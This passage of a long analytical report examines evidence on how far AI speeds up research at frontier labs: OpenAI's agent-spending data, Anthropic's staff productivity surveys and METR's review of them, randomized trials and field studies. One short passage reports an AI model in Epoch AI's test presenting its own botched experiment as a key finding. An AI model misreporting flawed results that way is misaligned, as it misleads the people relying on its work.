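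The true average must be higher, since some people below the median used something. If spending follows a lognormal curve, a common shape for quantities of which a few people have far more than the rest, OpenAI's two numbers imply an average of about $3,770 a day, four times the minimum. This guess depends heavily on the biggest users, because the top 1% would each use more than $52,000 a day and account for a third of the total. Udinmwen reported in November that top researchers used up to $23,000 a day. If that was close to the maximum, the guess is too high.

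The best available headcount comes from Mark Chen, who said in late 2025 that OpenAI's research organisation had about 500 people. It has probably grown since, so the table compares this figure and larger ones with the $50 billion that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend on compute in 2026.

| Research staff | Minimum per year | Share of $50 billion | Lognormal guess per year | Share of $50 billion |
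|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $118 million | 0.2% | $470 million | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | $235 million | 0.5% | $940 million | 1.9% |
| 2,000 | $470 million | 0.9% | $1.9 billion | 3.8% |

All of these shares are below the 5–10% of compute that AI 2027 projected for such agents. But median use doubled about every 26 days between late March and mid-August. If average use had grown at that rate, a share of 0.5% would have passed 5% within about three months. The average probably grew more slowly, because heavy users had less room to increase their use.

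The minimum leaves out a good deal of internal inference. It covers only the research organisation, although OpenAI's engineers, lawyers and recruiters also use agents. Even for researchers, the data on agents cover most but not all of their tools. The minimum also excludes inference for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and evaluations, as well as the compute for training runs that agents start, which may be far more than the agents themselves use.

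However, API prices overstate what OpenAI pays, because they include a margin. If half of the price is margin, OpenAI's cost is about $118 million rather than $235 million, and every share in the table falls by half. The $940 is thus a minimum for the value of the work at list prices, but not for its cost. API prices may still be the better guide to what OpenAI gives up if it is short of chips, because it could otherwise sell the computing time its researchers' agents use. It gives up very little if the agents run at night on chips that would otherwise be idle.

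On the larger estimates, agents were a substantial expense compared with staff in August 2026, though even then they didn't use a large share of OpenAI's compute. At $7,000 a day for 250 days, a researcher at the 90th percentile uses $1.75 million of inference a year. In its November update, OpenAI began to compare agent use with the cost of human labour.

### What the agents work on

OpenAI classified the tokens used by its researchers' agents according to Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026, most of the tokens went to writing research and infrastructure code. By August, token use had grown in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal share.

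This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But token counts are a poor measure of influence. A decision to cancel a project may take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. If a researcher asks an agent which of three ideas to try and follows the answer, the exchange shapes a month of work but adds few tokens to the total. An agent that monitors a run for days can produce a great many tokens even when nothing happens.

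The data may also miss some planning, because OpenAI classified only the tokens of coding agents, which leaves out researchers talking through ideas with ChatGPT. Codex produces 99.8% of all output tokens inside OpenAI, but its share for the average employee was only somewhat above 85%. The overall share is higher because people who use Codex heavily generate far more tokens than everyone else. A short ChatGPT conversation about research strategy would barely affect that total, even if it was important.

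The growth in monitoring and technical help is more informative, because the growth in technical help is consistent with lower attendance at OpenAI's office hours and less activity in its support channel.

### Experiments and the supply of chips

The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research progress than the amount of code, because labs learn which methods work by running experiments. In August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI says the rise is correlated with the use of Codex, but notes that its available compute has also grown significantly.

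That growth could explain a large increase by itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. If research kept the same share of the chips, the number of experimenters doubled, and experiments stayed the same size, each person could run more than twice as many experiments without help from AI. With so many more chips, a new record was likely whether or not agents contributed.

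The number of chips alone doesn't show how much agents contributed, because someone has to prepare the experiments that run on those chips. Agents may have let a limited staff keep many more chips busy. If so, OpenAI needed both the chips and the agents, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

A count of experiments also ignores their size. The record came in a summer when security restrictions had sharply reduced OpenAI's compute for reinforcement learning. Researchers may have run more experiments that each used fewer chips, or moved to work that the restrictions didn't affect. Ten small trials can teach a lab more than one large run, but they can also repeat a question that a more careful researcher would have tested once. A figure for experiments per unit of compute would help separate the effect of agents from that of new chips. The share of experiments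 that led to a change in a released model would be even more useful, though OpenAI might not know it until months later.

### Google's figure and Anthropic's redactions

When OpenAI released its September data, one of its employees asked other AI companies to do the same. Google has published a much less detailed figure on code. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. The figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 80%. It covers all of Google, including teams that work on search, maps and advertising, so it doesn't show how much of Google DeepMind's research code AI writes. It also doesn't show whether engineers produce more code than before, since AI's share could reach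 75% without any increase in the total.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR published its conclusions in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic does publish the number of lines of code its engineers merge, but a figure that is safe to show competitors may also reveal little about how the research is going.

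## Staff surveys of productivity gains

Logs of code and agent time don't measure the value of the work. The people who do the work may be better able to judge that, so Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much AI helps them. It reports most of the results in its system cards, the documents labs publish with new models to describe their capabilities, tests and risks.

Anthropic included these surveys in its safety testing. Its policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic used to check this with automated tasks, but by late 2025 its models were passing most of them. It also thought that asking staff about their real work might take fewer resources and be more accurate than building a representative set of tasks.

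### From twice to four times in five months

Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, then estimated how much more productive it made them. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or twice the output, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the output.

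A few large answers pulled the mean up. Nine participants reported gains below 100%, which together made up less than 900 of the 3,960 percentage points in the total. The other nine must therefore have averaged more than 340%, or 4.4 times the output. Most participants would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, which suggests that much of the gain came from the software around the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 and deliberately included people who weren't heavy users. Answers ranged from 30% to 700%. The median gain was again 100%, but the mean fell to 152%. If only one person answered 700%, the mean without that answer would be 115%. The heavy users in the first survey probably got more out of any model, so the new model may still have been more useful than the old one even though the median didn't change.

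In February, the main question Anthropic put to 16 staff was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" to clarify their views, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It still called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

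The figure of 4x first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Nine days later, section 2.3.5 of the *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) described the method, an informal Slack poll. Anthropic asked research staff how much AI had sped up their output over the past week, compared with having no access to any model. They could choose 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, or 20x and above. Anthropic told people to skip the poll if they hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview. The 130 respondents were volunteers, and their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x.

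In June, Anthropic described the 4x figure as the median respondent's answer, but 4x wasn't an option in the survey. With 130 answers, the median would be exactly 4x only if the two middle answers were 3x and 5x. Otherwise, the median was probably 3x or 5x, and Anthropic either rounded it or confused it with the geometric mean.

The scale may also have influenced the result. The lowest option was 1x, so nobody could report that AI had slowed them down. The geometric mean of the eight options is 3.2x, so random answers would have produced a figure not far below Anthropic's. The staff surely didn't choose at random, but someone with only a vague idea of the answer may well take a cue from the options.

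METR surveyed a broader group between February and April 2026. Its 349 respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students, founders and managers.

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | Gain in productivity | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff in more varied roles | Gain in productivity | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
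| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 volunteers on research teams | Output in the past week compared with no AI | Geometric mean about 4x |
| METR, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work | Medians from 1.4x to 2x |
| The same METR survey | The same people | Speed of work | Median 3x |

Anthropic's figure doubled between February and March, but the company also changed the question, the answer scale, how it recruited respondents and the kind of average it reported. A better model probably explains some of the increase, but these surveys can't show how much.

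A second survey about Mythos Preview suggests a smaller change. Anthropic asked 18 staff to compare the model with an entry-level researcher. One thought it could already replace such a person, and four thought it probably could after three months of work on its tools. Five of 16 staff had first given such answers about Opus 4.6, but none were left in the published result after Anthropic questioned them further. Anthropic didn't follow up with the five who gave such answers about Mythos Preview, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered their number. This difference in follow-up could account for the entire rise in the published results, from none of 16 to five of 18.

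For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also decided in advance that it would rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold only if the median productivity estimate was below 3x and fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher. A median of 4x would have been too high. Anthropic had warned that these limits would probably change, and it set none in advance for the Opus 4.6 survey.

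### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used the survey of 16 staff as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts this conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate.

One of METR's main objections was that the answer options didn't distinguish between probabilities below 50%. The lowest option for the model replacing an entry-level researcher was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who saw no chance. Someone trying to show that a risk is very low needs to distinguish between these cases.

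METR also thought that the framing might lead staff to understate what the model could do. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and its introduction said that staff's answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated both the framing and the small sample as minor issues.

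The follow-up conversations could also have biased the results, because Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. It had some reason to check, since several of them had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. But some of the other eleven may have made the opposite mistake, and Anthropic didn't check their answers in the same way. People may also find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in a direct message than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

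One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered it inaccurate to report that no participant believed the model met the threshold, since only fifteen had said that it did not. METR removed this objection from the updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

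Even a well-designed survey about replacing researchers would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, because AI progress might accelerate enormously without AI fully replacing researchers. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research.

METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the risk report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

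METR could criticise the wording of the survey because Anthropic had shared the questions privately. Anthropic also gave METR details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. In return, METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information, though Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to remove from future reviews.

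Anthropic didn't use its veto to block METR's critical review. Outsiders can't tell whether the veto made METR write more cautiously. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it had never come out.

### The dispute over the 4x figure

When Anthropic first published the 4x figure, it said it took the result seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. Greenblatt complained in his Redwood Research post that there was almost no public information about the survey, not even the question staff were asked. Outsiders also couldn't test the claim by using Mythos Preview, because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

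Greenblatt guessed that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x across the whole company and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. He thought reasonably informed Anthropic employees who had considered the matter in detail would also choose a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He described his estimate as low in both confidence and precision, and he hadn't measured the gain either. But he defined what he was estimating, which Anthropic hadn't yet done.

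He asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if it considered the survey a low-effort exercise. He also wanted Anthropic's leaders to state their own beliefs in precisely defined terms.

The Opus 4.7 system card met some of these requests. Anthropic published the question and said it was highly uncertain about the number, though it thought the poll was somewhat useful for tracking change over time. It didn't expect quick answers to such a question to be reliable, especially because many staff had moved to different kinds of work since the time of weaker models. It also noted that faster work on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same factor.

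The published wording cleared up only part of the confusion. The question was about all of a person's output in the past week, but an example below it limited the comparison to core team projects that people would have done with or without AI. Respondents who followed the example would leave out Cadillac tasks, which people would have skipped without AI, but those who skimmed it might count them.

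In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower" than 4x. Its reasons were that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the definition in the question, and that METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still found it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

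That claim can be true even if Greenblatt is right. If core work takes up half of someone's job and becomes four times faster while the rest doesn't change, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.6x for the whole job. Anthropic and Greenblatt may therefore disagree less than their figures suggest about how much faster people work on particular projects. It is hard to be sure, because Anthropic hasn't given a number for "somewhat lower".

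### Why people misjudge their own gains

AI changes which tasks people choose, and this can inflate the speedups they report. In an example from METR, someone spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If the rest of the work is no faster, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so that person can truthfully report a 3.9x speedup. But without AI, the website might not have been worth building. METR guesses that people who answered Anthropic's surveys may have calculated their gains this way.

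In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were minor fixes that employees said they would typically have given low priority.

Estimates based on records instead of memory also have this problem. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of coding-agent sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that Claude Code had sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treated this as a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

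Novelty can also distort the answers. People using a new model easily notice the tasks it speeds up most, but they may take longer to notice which other tasks now hold them up. This effect could have been strong in Anthropic's poll, which covered a single week with a model that staff had only recently begun to use. Inexperience could also have lowered the reported gains if staff hadn't yet learned to use the model well. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains.

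In its review, METR especially doubted that staff could predict how much three months of better tools would improve a new model they had barely used.

People find it hard to compare their work with working without AI because they have no recent example of the latter. An Anthropic employee who hasn't written code by hand for five months has to imagine how long last week's code would have taken that way. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the earlier staff study, also relied on people's distant memories, in this case of what percentage of their work had involved AI a year before.

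Consistent answers across surveys don't prove that people remember correctly, because respondents can share the same wrong impression. METR's median respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025. That is close to what developers in METR's trial from around that time believed, but those developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by 40 percentage points on average.

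The results also depend on who answers. Excluding METR's own staff and their contacts, only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to respond. At Anthropic, the respondents help build the product they are judging. The questionnaire for Anthropic's earlier study also began by asking for their names, which may have discouraged some unflattering answers.

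METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in its survey. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and therefore gave lower, more accurate answers. But they may have lowered their answers too far, or AI may help less with their work.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who had reported a gain in value of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could examine public results from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected the gain was in quantity or speed rather than value.

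Some errors instead cause staff to understate the gains. A person who thinks only about time saved may leave out a valuable project that would have been impossible without AI.

### What a better survey would ask

A survey can reduce the problem of task selection by asking about value instead of time. METR asked people how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as what they delivered last month. In the website example, the answer would depend on what the site was worth to the team, not on the hours it would have taken to build by hand.

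METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. This is close to parallel labour acceleration, while the question about months is closer to serial acceleration. The number of copies should usually be larger, but METR didn't clearly find this. Respondents may have missed the distinction or not thought it through. About two thirds of them triggered at least one of METR's checks for suspect answers, most commonly by giving shares of working time that added up to at least 150%.

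More careful questions also take longer to answer, and many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue. Anthropic had asked for only ten minutes of each person's time in its 18-person survey about Mythos Preview. A lab could ask fewer questions and give people more time for each.

For questions about replacing researchers, METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage, which would distinguish a very low estimate from one just under 50%. It also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how long participants had used the model and what kind of access they had. These changes would take little effort.

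METR suggests surveying managers and people who study productivity, because they are closer to being experts on what a company gains from AI tools. Redwood Research's Greenblatt would most like to hear from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in AI forecasting. He cares more about how well they understand the question than about whether they represent the whole staff. But people who follow AI forecasting may already have firm views about how fast AI is advancing, and managers may not see how much checking and correcting their teams do. A lab could survey both groups and publish the results separately. Greenblatt would also prefer an outside organisation to run the surveys, ideally in the same form at several companies.

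Researchers could also check people's answers against their choices. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because employers receive much of the benefit from the tools and because it used Claude to estimate the salaries. It suggests a more realistic version in which some participants actually lose access for a month. This would be expensive for a lab, but it would give those participants a recent experience of working without AI to compare with.

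METR also wants to survey the same people again. Its median respondent predicted a 2.5x gain in value by March 2027, and a repeat survey then could show whether respondents report a gain that large. Both figures would be self-reported, so people who consistently overestimate their gains could appear to have predicted them well.

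## Controlled experiments and field studies of AI assistance

In a randomised trial, people do a randomly chosen part of their work without AI. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on anyone's memory or imagination, whereas surveys ask people to imagine working without AI.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could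 use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Developers described each task before random assignment, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one task into three or by writing longer code. Earlier studies of real work had found gains of 14% to 51%, but they measured output in lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which AI can inflate.

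The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In terms of uplift, they thought they had worked at 1.25x their normal speed, but their measured speed was 0.84x. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

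Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for its answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where the AI could add less to what they already knew.

Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. The models in the trial are several generations old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The developers misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason to doubt self-reports, though nobody knows whether people misjudge it as badly with today's agents.

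### Why the repeat trial broke down

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the original developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

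Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without, for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without it.

A made-up example shows how this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 1.8 hours each and the other three to 0.4 hours each. All ten then take 13.8 hours instead of 20, a saving of 31%. But if the developer submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 10%, from 14 hours to 12.6. The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for those seven tasks, but the trial leaves out the three that AI speeds up most.

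Other choices probably pushed the estimate the same way. Some developers refused to take part, and METR thinks these were the people with the highest opinion of AI. Others abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, work without AI looked faster than it really was. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. A separate problem was that developers struggled to say how long tasks had taken with agents, because they often did something else while the agent ran.

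METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. This assumes that developers held back tasks on which AI really would have helped, but the first trial gives some reason to doubt their judgement. Some may have held back tasks simply because they find manual coding tedious. The estimates are still too low if developers exaggerate how much AI helps but are right about which tasks it helps with most.

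METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that its data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models. The intervals alone don't establish this, and the case rests partly on interviews with the developers and the likely direction of the bias. METR calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the change.

METR is considering several new study designs. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing them but make the work less realistic. It could also assign each developer to work with AI on every task or on none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

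### Twice the pull requests at one company

Researchers can compare people's output before and after they adopt AI, which avoids asking anyone to give it up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

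AI may not explain the whole increase, because the company changed in other ways during those months. To account for this, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46x what it would otherwise have been. Two other methods, which use only people who hadn't yet adopted AI as the comparison, put the average effect of adoption at 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from no effect. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI use.

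The company had also made the number of pull requests a target, but developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers merged more code, but He and colleagues had no measure of what the code accomplished.

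The extra code roughly doubled each reviewer's load, because the company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. Developers didn't reverse changes any more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed.

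AI developers' public code gives weaker signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organisations, and found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the typical gap between these and pull requests with it was 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Labs keep most of their important code private and may review it differently.

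### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the gains from AI tools past pull requests to released software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives its estimates for autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

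| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits, which record what developers do, rose by 180%, while releases, the numbered versions that other people can use, rose by 30%. The number of commits per release therefore more than doubled. If productivity were measured by commits alone, it would appear to have almost tripled, which is far more than the growth in released software.

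Each release may contain more than it used to, in which case 30% understates the gain. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces to see whether the public was using more software. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

The figures for commits and releases also come from somewhat different groups of developers. The release analysis included only developers who had made a release in the weeks before adopting AI. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 of about 17,300 users.

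Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort. At one, the relationship is the square-root formula used earlier for the invented researcher. With equal weights for code *C* and other work *H*, and an elasticity of 0.25, the value of the result is

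value = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *C* rises from 1 to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, value rises only to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. The invented researcher, who became five times faster at coding, gained 2.2x under the square-root formula. Under this one, she gains about 1.26x if she divides her hours as before, or 1.8x if she moves more than half of her coding hours to other work. The equal weights are an assumption, and Demirer and colleagues' full model has several stages. But the example shows how much a forecast of research speed depends on a quantity that nobody has measured inside a lab.

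Their estimate also depends on interpreting the pattern as a bottleneck. If AI writes wordier code, or people use it to start projects they don't plan to release, lines of code and commits will grow faster than releases even when no reviewer is overloaded.

These averages give every developer equal weight, however little they code. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A lab's engineers are probably more like the second group.

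The two studies differ on whether better models increased the gains. Demirer et al. found that, among people who began using Claude Code soon after its launch, the effect rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. He et al. found that output rose with accumulated use, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases. This comparison was weak because only 36 developers at the company still worked without AI after the last release. The difference matters for forecasts because gains from practice end once people have learned a tool, while the models are still improving.

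### Anthropic's tests on research tasks

None of these studies covers AI research itself, which involves choosing experiments and interpreting results as well as writing code. Anthropic has tested its models on three kinds of research task.

In the first, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster, but doesn't say how much further a person would get with more time.

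The rise from 3 to 52 on an unchanged task is good evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. The company warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains its products.

The second test was an open research problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed,

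share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is that of the strong model after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 64.6 would recover 23% of the gap, and one that scored 79.4 would recover 97%. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97%, designing every experiment themselves.

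The agents also worked far longer, using 800 hours in total, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have used about 80. The comparison therefore doesn't show which did better per hour, though a lab may not care if agent hours are cheap and can run in parallel. More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Agents can try many ideas against a fixed score and keep whatever raises it, but this works less well when nobody has found a score that captures the goal.

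Anthropic's third test measured judgement, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude went off in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's proposal better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier.

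Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, so even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of winning. It ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. This second result also suggests that the Claude judge didn't simply favour proposals from Claude models, though a mild bias could still have added some points to the 64%. How often a model would beat the researcher over a whole project depends on how often the researcher chooses poorly. If one moment in five were like the first set and the rest like the second, the model's choice would be better 29% of the time. For the model to win half the time, about two moments in three would have to be like the first set. The test is better evidence that a model could help a researcher who is stuck than that it could take over directing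 the work.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In Anthropic's tests, the agents either tried to improve a score or chose a single next step. Epoch AI has given models whole pieces of its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 such tasks in October 2026. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

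In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) regard 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A timer exposes mistakes when the task is to make code run faster, but here someone had to notice that the conclusion was wrong.

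Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that again none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general AI capabilities.

There were no passes partly because of how Epoch AI chooses tasks. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing failures even as automation spreads. Epoch AI's test also measures whether AI can replace an employee on a task, not how much time an employee would save by correcting the AI's draft.

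### What carries over to a frontier lab

The exact multiples from outside companies probably don't apply to a lab, whose staff use newer models and use them far more. In April 2026 the developers studied by He and colleagues spent an average of $856 a month on Claude Code. By August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day. In the study, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing. This might suggest large gains at OpenAI, but heavy use could be a result of high output as well as a cause, since productive people may use more AI.

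The type of code probably matters at a lab too. METR's developers were slowest where they knew a large, old project well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. Labs have both kinds of code. An engineer who maintains the software for large training runs may gain much less than a researcher who writes a throwaway script for one experiment.

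Limits on human review clearly apply at AI labs too, since Anthropic reports the same bottleneck. Labs are also limited by the supply of chips for experiments, which these studies don't capture. The drop from 180% more commits to 30% more releases is therefore a reason to expect a drop at labs too, but it doesn't show how large that drop would be.

A randomised trial inside a lab would show more directly whether AI speeds up its researchers. Anthropic's account of its own research mentions none, and no other frontier lab appears to have published one on its researchers, though some may have run them privately. The closest public example is a 2024 trial at Google, cited by Becker and colleagues, in which software engineers completed an assigned coding task 21% faster with AI. The task was artificial, the tools are now old, and the participants weren't a sample of DeepMind's researchers.

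A lab could avoid some of METR's difficulties because it can assign work to its employees instead of relying on volunteers to submit it. But the group without AI would work more slowly, which is a serious drawback for a lab racing its competitors. Randomly choosing which employees get early access to a new model would slow the lab less, but would show only how much the new model improves on the previous one.

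## The pace of model improvement as evidence of acceleration

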